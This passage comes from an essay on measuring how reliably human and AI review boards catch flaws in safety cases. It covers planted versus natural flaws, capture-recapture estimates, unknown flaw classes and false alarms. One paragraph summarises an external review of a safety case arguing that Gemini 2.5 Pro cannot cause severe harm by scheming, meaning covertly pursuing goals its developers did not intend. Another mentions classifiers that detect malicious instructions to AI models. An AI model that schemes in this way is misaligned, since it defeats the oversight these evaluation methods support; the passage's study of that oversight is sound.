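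Better mutation tools could imitate some of the faults in the other 27%. But 17% of all the real faults had no obvious counterpart among small changes to the code, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. A similar flaw in a safety case might be an unsuitable method of analysis, which a tester would have trouble reproducing by altering only single sentences. Just and colleagues also report that other researchers repeated the space-program study with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults.

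A real fault can be linked to some mutant even if most mutants are unrealistic. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad used a stricter definition of a link, under which a mutant had to make exactly the same checks fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons. About 51% of their 144 real faults had at least one such mutant, but only 9.9% of the 32,002 mutants met the standard. So someone could plant a close imitation of many real flaws, but a planted flaw picked at random is unlikely to be one.

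In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) applied mutation testing to past code changes at Google that had introduced high-priority faults. It reported mutants (planted faults) that the existing tests missed and that the tests added with the later repair caught, so it would have given useful warnings before those faults occurred. This is good evidence that planted faults help people improve their tests, but it does not show that tests catch the same share of real faults as of mutants.

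Catch rates on planted and real faults can also both be high simply because more checking was done. Larger test suites catch more faults of both kinds, and *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research in which the correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection weakened once suite size was held fixed. Similarly, a review board that spends three weeks on each case will probably catch more planted and more natural flaws than one that spends three days. The two catch rates would then rise together across boards, but they could still differ within any one board.

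*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examines whether test suites with higher mutation scores, meaning they catch a larger share of planted faults, also catch more real bugs. The link was weak among suites written by the same model. Between models it was mostly moderate to strong, with correlations of up to about 0.7 for suites of a fixed small size. If review boards are similar, a planted-flaw test may be a reasonable way to choose between two boards but a poor way to estimate the share of natural flaws either one misses.

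Planted faults have been easier to catch than real ones, harder, or about the same, depending on who made them and how the makers chose which to keep. No fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from the planted catch rate, would therefore work in every case. The figures above are for test suites, not people reading arguments, so none of them transfers directly to safety cases. A tester has to measure the difference for the reviewers and flaws in question.

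### Estimating how many natural flaws remain

One old method seems to use planted flaws to estimate the number of natural ones without that measurement. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed it for software in the early 1970s. It works like estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing tagged fish and checking what share of a later catch is tagged.

Suppose a tester plants 50 flaws in a set of documents, and reviewers find 45 of them (90%) along with 18 natural flaws. If they also found 90% of the natural flaws, there were 18 / 0.9 = 20 to begin with, and 2 are left.

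Now suppose natural flaws are half as easy to find. The reviewers have then found only 45% of them, so there were 18 / 0.45 = 40 natural flaws, and 22 are left. The reviewers' results are the same in both calculations, but eleven times as many flaws remain in the second.

We cannot tell from the counts which calculation is right, because the number of natural flaws found is the total number of natural flaws multiplied by the catch rate on them, and both are unknown. The eighteen found could be most of a small total or less than half of a large one. Planting more flaws would give a more precise catch rate for planted flaws but would not solve this problem.

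A second, independent review can help. Suppose another team examines the same documents and finds 20 natural flaws, 9 of which the first team had also found. The first team's estimated catch rate is then 45%, which gives an estimated total of 40 natural flaws. This method uses no planted flaws, but the estimated catch rate will be too high if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The second team should therefore have more time, different expertise and no access to the first team's findings.

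### Testing reviewers on past cases

The most direct way to measure the catch rate on natural flaws is to give reviewers real safety cases that were later shown to be unsound. These might come from incident investigations, audits or regulators' files. The record of each flaw must be specific enough to identify which claim loses its support and why, because a note as vague as "flaw in Lemma 9" will lead to arguments about scoring. People who did not write the record should confirm that the flaw breaks the case.

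The tester should use the developer's first submission, before any corrections, and remove dates and names that would reveal the outcome. Reviewers who remember the case or the accident that followed it should not take part. A language model's training data may include accounts of a famous failure, so the cases given to a model should be private or more recent than that data. The cases should also resemble current submissions in technology and length, which the withdrawn papers in the study by Teo and colleagues did not. Everything else should match the planted-flaw test, including the deadline, the mix of flawed and sound cases, and the rule for what counts as a rejection.

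Real flaws on file may be harder or easier to catch than most, depending on how the case got there. If an earlier board accepted the case and an accident exposed the flaw, the flaw has already escaped one review and is probably harder to catch than most. If an earlier board rejected the case because it caught the flaw, the flaw is probably easier than most. Testing reviewers only on accident cases could therefore understate how well they do, and using only past rejections would overstate it. The tester should include both and report them separately. Neither source contains flaws that nobody ever discovered, so the measured catch rate may still be somewhat too high. Choosing cases at random for a deep audit avoids much of this selection bias but costs more.

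Many organisations will have only a few suitable cases. Ten are better than none, but if a board rejects eight of the ten, the 95% interval for its catch rate still runs from about 44% to 97%. A tester with so few cases can copy each documented flaw into several sound cases and carry all its consequences through the text. The copies are still planted flaws, but they imitate mistakes that developers have made.

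In the running illustration, suppose the review board now examines 60 past cases that have documented natural flaws and reflect the natural mix. It rejects 48 of them, a catch rate of 80%, compared with 95% on planted flaws. The invented results by class are as follows.

| Flaw class | Planted flaws: cases rejected | Natural flaws: cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | 8 of 10 | 21 of 30 |
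| Unsupported inference | 19 of 20 | 15 of 18 |
| Evidence from the wrong setting | 30 of 30 | 12 of 12 |
| All classes | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

Part of the fall comes from the different mix of flaws. Half of the planted flaws were evidence from the wrong setting, which the board always catches, but half of the natural flaws are missing hazards. Reweighting the planted results by the natural shares gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.2 × 100% = 88.5%, so the mix accounts for 6.5 of the 15 points. The other 8.5 points come from the board missing a larger share of natural flaws than of planted flaws within the same class.

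That split is rough because some classes are small, but the overall fall is better supported. If the board's true catch rate were the same on both kinds of flaw, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. The 95% interval for the board's catch rate on natural flaws runs from about 68% to 89%, so even its upper end is below the 95% catch rate that the board's defenders quoted.

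The 15-point fall in the catch rate quadruples the share of unsound cases that the board misses, from 5% to 20%. If its specificity is still 90%, which nobody has yet measured, its acceptance divides the odds that a case is unsound by 4.5 instead of 18. At a base rate of 50%, the residual risk then rises from 5.3% to 18%, with a range of about 11% to 26% from the uncertainty in the new catch rate alone. For a decision-maker who will tolerate a risk of 1%, the highest acceptable base rate falls from about 15% to about 4%.

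## Looking for kinds of flaw that nobody planted

The 60 planted flaws and the 60 natural flaws in the running illustration all belong to three classes: missing hazards, unsupported inferences and evidence from the wrong setting. Developers may also introduce other kinds of flaw. The board has never been tested on those, so its results don't show how often it would catch them.

Planting more flaws of the same three classes would not help. Let u be the share of natural flaws that fall outside the planted classes. Then

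overall catch rate = (1 − u) × (catch rate inside the planted classes) + u × (catch rate outside them)

A tester who planted 6,000 flaws instead of 60 would know the board's catch rate on planted flaws of those classes almost exactly, but would know no more about u, the share of natural flaws outside those classes, or about the board's catch rate on them. If the board catches 80% of natural flaws inside the planted classes and u is 20%, its overall catch rate on natural flaws could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on how many of the outside flaws it catches.

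If, for illustration, u is 20% and the board catches only 10% of flaws outside the planted classes, its overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 66%. With a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 50%, this drop from 80% to 66% raises the residual risk from 18% to 27%. The unplanted classes make up a fifth of the flaws but more than half of the misses. Even if training led the board to catch every flaw in the three planted classes, its overall catch rate would reach only 82%.

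None of the 60 flaws in the past cases fell outside the three classes, but this does not show that flaws of other kinds are rare. If a fifth of natural flaws fell outside those classes, a random sample of 60 would almost certainly include some. Records of past flaws are not a random sample, however, as the previous section explained. For example, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities at one organisation. The vulnerabilities were found through rewards for outside researchers, commissioned attacks and the organisation's own engineers, and each source tended to turn up some classes more than others.

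### What a list of flaw classes covers

A tester who wants a wider list can start with *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which identifies seven broad categories of defeaters, the reasons for doubt described earlier. The categories come from a search of two decades of literature for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

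| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone flew successfully before, so all its parts work |
| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
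| Adversarial action | Someone jams the communications on purpose |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

This list is wider than the illustrative board's. A tester who compared the two might notice that nobody had planted a case that ignores sabotage or relies on a single transmitter.

The taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues is still a list of what people have already noticed. It comes from only six safety arguments in 10 papers, partly because many published cases do not mention defeaters. Its "uncertainty" category includes unknown unknowns, but a tester can't plant a flaw that nobody has thought of. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may discourage people from looking for new kinds of defeater.

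The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case suggests which flaws a tester might leave out. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes problems with the argument's scope, the hazards it covered and the theory behind it.

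The case did not define "severe harm". It applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also identified routes to harm that the case did not clearly address, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming, or staff relying on AI so heavily that safety controls weaken.

The theory was that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. It rested partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers'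 own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. It was an accident rather than sabotage, but it shows that ordinary controls can fail to stop a single very harmful change.

A tester working from the seven categories might well not think of planting these problems, even though they are easy to fit into the categories afterwards. An undefined term, for instance, counts as an ambiguous requirement. A false theory is also hard to plant by editing a passage or two, because the whole case depends on it.

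Each reviewer first read the case independently, without starting from a list of flaws, and the team later worked out its own routes to harm to compare with DeepMind's. The work took six people about a day a week for three months, far more time than is available for most ordinary reviews.

### Omissions that every reviewer misses

The tester who plants flaws and the board that looks for them have often learned from the same standards and accident reports. If those sources neglect some kind of flaw, the board may not think to look for it, and its score will stay high if the tester didn't think to plant it either.

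In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found a blind spot that a whole group of AI reviewers shared. Litvak drew up 62 categories of error in experimental psychology, in areas such as statistics, measurement and causal inference, and planted 10 errors in each of 10 published papers. Eleven AI systems then reviewed the papers. Nine were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some the same model with different settings, and two were commercial reviewing tools. A language model decided whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

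The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and all eleven systems caught 93. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's disclosures about pre-registration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

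Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, and the models soon reached the top score. Making the harder set required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The first set alone would have made the models look close to perfect and would not have revealed their trouble with omissions.

The pooled result of 93 is less impressive than it sounds, because the systems together made 3,641 comments on the ten papers and nobody checked how many were right. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify every one by hand, so a few of the seven could be bad test items, though it would be odd for that to happen only with deletions.

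*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a plausible reason why omissions are hard for both test writers and reviewers. It studied language models that write and check answer keys. The models detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. But they also complained about correct keys, so some of those detections would have happened anyway. With these false alarms subtracted, the detection rates were 30% for additions and 9% for omissions, and the 9% was not clearly different from zero.

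A reviewer can question an extra answer because it is on the page, but to notice a missing one, the reviewer has to think of it, which the key's author failed to do. The models in the main experiments answered without step-by-step reasoning. Allowing that reasoning removed the gap between judging answers and listing them when a simple rule defined the full set, but no simple rule defines every hazard of a system.

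*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what someone had removed from a text. The models did poorly, but they did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Safety engineers could similarly give developers a template with a space for each required item, such as the date the battery monitor was last calibrated. A missing item would then show up as a blank. This helps only with items that someone thought to include in the template.

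Using several AI reviewers also helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The study could not determine how much of this came from shared training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard.

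### Weighting each class by how often reviewers miss it

Litvak did not know how common each category of error is in real papers, and suggested a way to estimate it. Researchers would run the best available reviewers on real papers, sort the errors they find into categories, and divide each count by the catch rate for that category. If reviewers catch 10% of planted errors in a category and find three natural ones, there were probably about 30. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false negative rate, but the example in the paper inverts the catch rate.)

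This is Mills's calculation from the previous section, done separately for each class, so it shares the weakness that natural errors may be harder or easier to catch than planted ones.

The formula also fails when the catch rate is zero, as Litvak acknowledges. Reviewers who never catch a certain kind of error will find none in real papers, however many errors those papers contain. The calculation is then zero divided by zero, so any number of errors fits the data.

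The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. If reviewers catch one planted error out of 20, the obvious multiplier is 20, but the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the multiplier could be as small as 4 or as large as several hundred. For a class missing from the planted list, the tester has no catch rate to divide by.

### Errors that one method of checking cannot detect

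In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an automatic check always caught some faults and never caught others. Dong packaged each of 74 correct scientific programs with a log of its run, a file of results and a short written report, then made a faulty copy of each package.

In 49 of the faulty copies, the documents disagreed. For example, the report might give a number with two digits swapped while the log had the right one. In the other 25, Dong fabricated a result by multiplying the real one by 1,000 or changing it by 5%, and made the same change in the log, the results file and the report, so the documents agreed.

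The automatic check traced every number in the report back to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports, none of the 25 fabrications and none of the 74 correct packages. A tester who had planted only inconsistencies would have measured a catch rate of 100%, with a 95% interval of 93% to 100%. Planting thousands more inconsistencies would have narrowed the interval, but the tester still would not have learned that the check missed fabrications.

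Dong also had a language model read each package four times. It flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the program. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags relied on wrong calculations, which leaves 21 with sound reasons. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that Dong had meant to be correct. Eight of those flags pointed to real mistakes Dong had made in building the packages, and four were wrong.

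The two methods complement each other, at least for packages small enough to recalculate by hand. The same applies to safety cases. A reviewer who only checks that every claim cites a document, and that the document contains the cited figure, cannot notice that the test behind the figure was badly designed. To find that kind of flaw, someone has to redo part of the analysis without relying on the developer's documents.

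### Holding back whole classes

A tester can find out how well a reviewer copes with unfamiliar flaws by keeping some classes of flaw secret from everyone who prepares the reviewer. This includes the people who train a human board's members and write its checklists, or whoever adjusts a language model or its instructions. Holding back individual flaws is not enough, because other examples of the same class may already have taught the reviewer what to look for.

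The difference can be large. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious instructions to AI models, scoring each by the chance that it rates a random malicious instruction as more suspicious than a random harmless one. One typical classifier scored 0.996 when the researchers held back random examples from the training datasets, but 0.912 when they held back a whole dataset at a time. It ranked pairs wrongly about 22 times as often in the second test. Datasets differ in style as well as in the attacks they contain, so this is only an analogy for held-out flaw classes.

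Suppose a tester has ten classes of flaw, shows seven to the people preparing a reviewer and holds back three. The tester then plants 20 flaws from each of those three, and the reviewer catches 18, 14 and 4. The overall rate is 60%, but it is a poor guide to the rate for the next unfamiliar class, because the three rates run from 20% to 90%. For that prediction, the sample size is three classes, not 60 flaws. Holding back more classes and planting fewer flaws from each would be better.

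Once the people preparing the reviewer learn which classes of flaw the tester held back, those classes are no longer unfamiliar, so the next test needs new ones. The test measures how the reviewer does on flaws that are new to the reviewer, but it can't include flaws that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to think of the held-back classes.

### Comparing independent reviewers

The previous section used the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate the total number of flaws. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

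N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain unfound. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If only 8 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 37 or 38 in total, with 10 or 11 unfound.

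The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If there are also 10 flaws that neither reviewer can see, the counts of 20, 15 and 10 do not change, so the estimate is still 5 unfound flaws, but the true number is 15.

Another of Dong's experiments lets us check the formula against a known total. Dong planted one fault in each of 140 tables of scientific data, then ran an automatic validator and a language model on them. The validator flagged 92 of the faulty tables, the model identified the planted fault in 61, and 43 tables were in both groups. From those counts, the formula estimates a total of about 131 faults, with 21 unfound. The actual figures were 140 and 30.

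That is fairly close, partly because two errors offset each other. The 30 included all 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled some of the values that the data were meant to predict. Neither the validator nor the model detected this fault in any table, which biased the estimate downward. On the other faults, the validator and the model tended to catch different ones, so their findings overlapped less than those of independent reviewers would have, which biased the estimate upward. Without the shuffled tables, the formula would still have given 131, but the true total would have been 120.

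The estimates tend to be too low with human reviewers. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues applied several versions of the method to inspections of requirements documents by NASA software professionals. The defects were natural, and the researchers knew the total number found in each document by the end of the project or experiment. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others typically had errors of 5% to 16%. The true errors may be larger, because the known total left out any defects that nobody found.

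Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also concluded, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because its assumptions do not fully hold in software work. They proposed a correction based on past experience, but it can't account for flaws that nobody found in the past either.

So an organisation should use at least four reviewers if it can, and treat the result as a probable minimum. It also needs a record of who found what, which many organisations do not keep. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues report that practitioners track defeaters inconsistently, and propose a standard form whose fields include who found each defeater, their expertise and how they found it.

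### Counting the classes seen only once

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws remain in the documents under review. A decision-maker may also want to know how likely the next flaw is to be of a kind nobody has seen. The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this probability by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of flaws seen.

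Suppose deep audits have found 60 natural flaws, and 12 of them are the only example of their class. The estimated chance that the next flaw will be of a new class is then 12 / 60, or 20%. This is reasonable because the auditors could have found any of the 60 flaws last, and that last flaw would have been of a new class only if it was the sole example of its class, which is true for 12 of them.

If the other 48 flaws all belong to the board's three planted classes, then a fifth of the flaws fall outside those classes, as in the running illustration. Adding the 12 new classes to the planted list is worth doing but may not help much. When every class outside the original three has appeared only once, there are probably many more such classes, and the next flaw outside the three is likely to belong to a class not yet seen.

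The estimate depends on how finely the auditors divide the classes. If they had sorted all 60 flaws into the three broad classes, no class would have appeared only once and the estimate would have been zero. The auditors therefore need to choose a definition of "new" that matters for the decision before they start counting. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting an AI failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have dealt with it. For a review board, a flaw could count as new if nothing in the current checklist would lead a member to look for it.

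Li and colleagues also developed a version for testers who keep checking the estimate and stop when it is low enough, a practice that would make an ordinary confidence bound unreliable. They tried it on records of AI coding agents at work, with 538 categories of failure. At the start, about 15% of sessions contained a failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session had fallen below 10%. Most review boards won't see that many safety cases, so their estimates will remain rough.

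The method also assumes that the flaws are a random sample of those in future submissions, and that the auditors recognise a flaw when they see one. If they consistently overlook some kind of flaw, they never count it, and the estimate can fall towards zero while the board keeps accepting cases that contain it.

Finally, the estimate does not measure how serious a new class of flaw might be. A class that makes up 1% of natural flaws has about a 55% chance of being absent from a sample of 60, however much harm it could do.

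## Measuring false alarms on sound cases

The illustrative board has reviewed only unsound cases, so the 90% specificity in the calculations above is still an assumption. To check it, a tester has to give the board sound cases and count how many it accepts.

When the board rejects a sound case, the developer loses time and money, but no unsafe system goes into use. False alarms still matter to someone who fears only wrong acceptances, because a low specificity can make an acceptance worthless, as the example of the die showed. Suppose the board becomes stricter, so that its catch rate on natural flaws rises from 80% to 90% and its specificity falls from 90% to 45%. It now accepts half as many unsound cases and half as many sound ones, so the residual risk stays at 18% for a base rate of 50%. The board accepts fewer unsound cases in total, which is worth something, but rejecting every case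 would reduce that number to zero. Greater strictness makes an acceptance more trustworthy only if it reduces misses by a larger proportion than it reduces correct acceptances.

### When staff learn to override rejections

False alarms do further damage if people stop taking rejections seriously. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 submissions are unsound. A board with a catch rate of 80% and a specificity of 90% rejects 80 unsound cases and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. Managers who notice this will be tempted to overrule the board.

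If managers overrule 30% of rejections and can't tell correct rejections from mistaken ones, the catch rate of the whole process falls from 80% to 56%. Its specificity rises to 93%, because the managers also accept some sound cases that had been wrongly rejected, but the residual risk roughly doubles, from 2.4% to 5.0%.

Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns about prescriptions. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent harm. Override rates can exceed 90%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital whose new system averaged 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew the system and redesigned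 it to produce 75% fewer alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or a known exception, so a high override rate does not prove carelessness.

Programmers treat AI reviewers similarly. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,791 comments that AI reviewers made on open-source Python projects. Developers left 15,652 of them unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of those. In a sample of 470 such discussions, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developers had designed the code that way on purpose. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial tool. The temptation to dismiss a reviewer's objections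 is the same for safety cases, but these rates don't carry over because ignoring a comment on code is much easier than overruling a review board.

### The trade-off in Dong's code experiments

The clearest measurements of how catches and false alarms vary together come from Dong, whose work on fabricated results and faulty data tables we discussed in the previous section. In the experiments on ordinary code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Dong kept the 110 solutions that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, and sampled 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra then reviewed each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if any of the eight reviews raised an objection serious enough to block it.

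A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings flagged 30.0% of them, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three model families raised the catch rate to 48.2% and the share of correct programs flagged to 36.0%. The catch rates are low partly because the visible tests had already missed these defects.

In another experiment, each program was meant to solve one step of a scientific problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, eight readings flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. Dong then rewrote the instructions to say that the program should deliver that step. On the same programs, the flagged share fell to 72.8% of defective programs and 36.0% of correct ones.

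The last column of this table applies the earlier formula to Dong's figures, assuming that half of the programs are defective before review.

| Code and review method | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 45% |
| Short functions, three families pooled | 48.2% | 36.0% | 45% |
| Short functions, eight readings with an added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 38% |
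| Scientific code, whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | 28% |
| Scientific code, one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 30% |

Pooling the three families raised the catch rate by 18 points, but a program that got through was still about as likely to be defective as before. The whole-problem instructions had a catch rate 15 points higher than the single-step ones, but they let through only half as many correct programs, and the residual risk was nearly the same for both.

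The added instruction told the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover. It led to about as many false alarms as pooling did and caught more defects, so it seems to have been the better method, although the uncertainty intervals for the two catch rates overlap. This comparison is possible only because the false alarm rates are known and happen to be close.

Without sound cases in the test, a tester can make almost any reviewer look better than another by choosing which objections count. Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same short functions. When only blocking objections counted, Terra caught 30.0% of the defective programs and flagged 16.0% of the correct ones, while Sonnet caught 3.6% and flagged 3.3%. When any objection counted, Terra caught 34.5% and flagged 19.3%, while Sonnet caught 59.1% and flagged 34.0%. The experiment shows that a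 catch rate depends on the rule for counting objections, but it does not show which model is the better auditor, because Dong ran them with different sampling settings.

Human boards also have rules for combining their members' verdicts. If any one of five members can veto a case, and each wrongly vetoes 5% of sound cases independently of the others, the board rejects 23% of sound cases. A catch rate measured under that rule would not apply to the same five people deciding by majority vote.

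A better reviewer can still improve one rate without worsening the other. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of chip-design modules, one correct and one faulty in each pair. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty modules and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, missed 1.8% of the faulty modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, so a ranking by catch rate alone would put it above Haiku. GPT-4.1 also sometimes rejected a faulty module for a bad reason. In one case, it objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the faulty reset circuit.

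Asking the models to trace the design and give their reasons before their verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help in Mahmud's tests, because the model usually gave the same answer all five times.

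### When "sound" cases turn out to be flawed

A false alarm rate is reliable only if the tester is right that the items were sound. Dong's study of scientific results shows how easily the tester can be wrong. Each of the 74 packages meant to be correct had passed automatic checks before the main test. For example, the program had to reproduce the reported value, and a script had to reproduce the log exactly. Even so, the AI auditor flagged 12 of the packages, and eight of those had real defects.

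Seven of the eight packages contained a report that described the program's inputs as coming from a certain file, when they were written into the command itself. Two packages, including one of those seven, had a wrong unit label. At face value, the auditor's false alarm rate was 12 out of 74, or 16%. Leaving out these eight packages and counting only the four mistaken flags, it was about 6%.

Dong had already found other problems in trial runs. In the results study, no file in the package performed the run that the report described, and the auditor correctly objected. In the data study, a table and its documentation used different names for the same column. Dong's instructions also contributed to the high rate of flags on correct scientific code, since some objections were that a program for one step did not solve the whole problem.

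Dong concludes that clean items must be clean by the auditor's standard, and that the tester should read every flag on them. The same problem could arise with a review board. If the board's rules require an operator training plan, and the tester supplies cases without one because it seems unimportant, the resulting rejections are the tester's mistake.

An item labeled faulty can also turn out to be sound. Mahmud found six supposedly faulty chip modules that were equivalent to the correct versions and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the apparent misses.

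### Where to find sound cases

Because one serious flaw makes a safety case unsound, showing that a case is sound means ruling out every such flaw, including kinds nobody has thought of. No organisation has a stock of cases that have met that standard, so a tester has to use a substitute.

**Matched pairs.** The tester can have reviewers judge the same case with and without a planted flaw. In one of Dong's experiments, the auditor blocked 90 of 92 programs with an injected defect and 11 of the same 92 programs without it. Since each pair differed only in the defect, the difference between the two results shows the defect's effect, even if some of the original programs had flaws of their own. But the 12% of original programs blocked is the false alarm rate only if all the originals were sound. Otherwise, it may include correct catches of flaws that were already there.

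With this study design, crude planted flaws don't distort the measured specificity. Mahmud had a real fault and an artificial one for each of 42 chip designs. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones, but they rejected the correct designs about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%).

The same reviewer should not see both versions. Most of the models in Mahmud's study did better when they could compare the two side by side, which reviewers can't do in an ordinary review. With a human board, the tester can give the two versions to different panels, chosen at random.

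Some arguments are short enough for someone to check completely. For the drone's battery, an expert could verify the calibration certificate, measure the charge, repeat the trial flights and examine each step of the reasoning. Using such arguments to measure false alarms assumes that reviewers treat a two-page argument as they would a 500-page one, which is doubtful. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to any given claim, and one objection is enough for rejection. A sound argument with ten claims would then pass 90% of the time, and one with 200 claims 13%. In Mahmud's tests, longer designs with several interacting parts also drew the most false rejections.

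Even small items can be hard to check completely. Dong re-ran the review of the 150 short programs that had passed every hidden test, and the auditor flagged 20. For two of these, the program and the official solution gave different answers on an input that no test covered, so the hidden tests could not settle whether those objections were false alarms. For another nine, the answers matched on every input that Dong could extract from the objections. The remaining nine objections yielded no usable input. Nothing suggests that most of the 20 objections were right.

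A tester can measure false alarms on repaired historical cases, whose flaws the developer found and corrected. The original and repaired versions form a matched pair with a natural flaw, which makes a better test than a planted flaw if little else changed. Treating the repaired version as sound assumes that the repair worked and that no other serious flaw remained. Repaired cases have also had more scrutiny than ordinary ones, so they may be unusually tidy and easy to accept.

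In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. The researchers labelled each patch correct or incorrect mainly by tests derived from the official fix. Across three effort settings, the models rejected the patch in 27 of 315 reviews of patches labelled correct, or 9%. Most of these objections concerned behaviour that the official fix shares. Either the reviewer was wrong or the official fix has the same defect, and a label based on that fix can't show which.

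A tester who has no cases known to be sound can have the board review ordinary submissions and ask experts whether any of its objections really breaks the case. This assumes that the experts can judge this correctly, and it takes a lot of their time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers. They judged 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best-rated human reviewer to be correct, compared with between 82% and 86% of those by three AI reviewers.

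When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, two people giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less affected by this imbalance, and it indicates much stronger agreement than the comparison with chance does. The 14% disagreement still matters to a tester trying to measure a false alarm rate of 10%.

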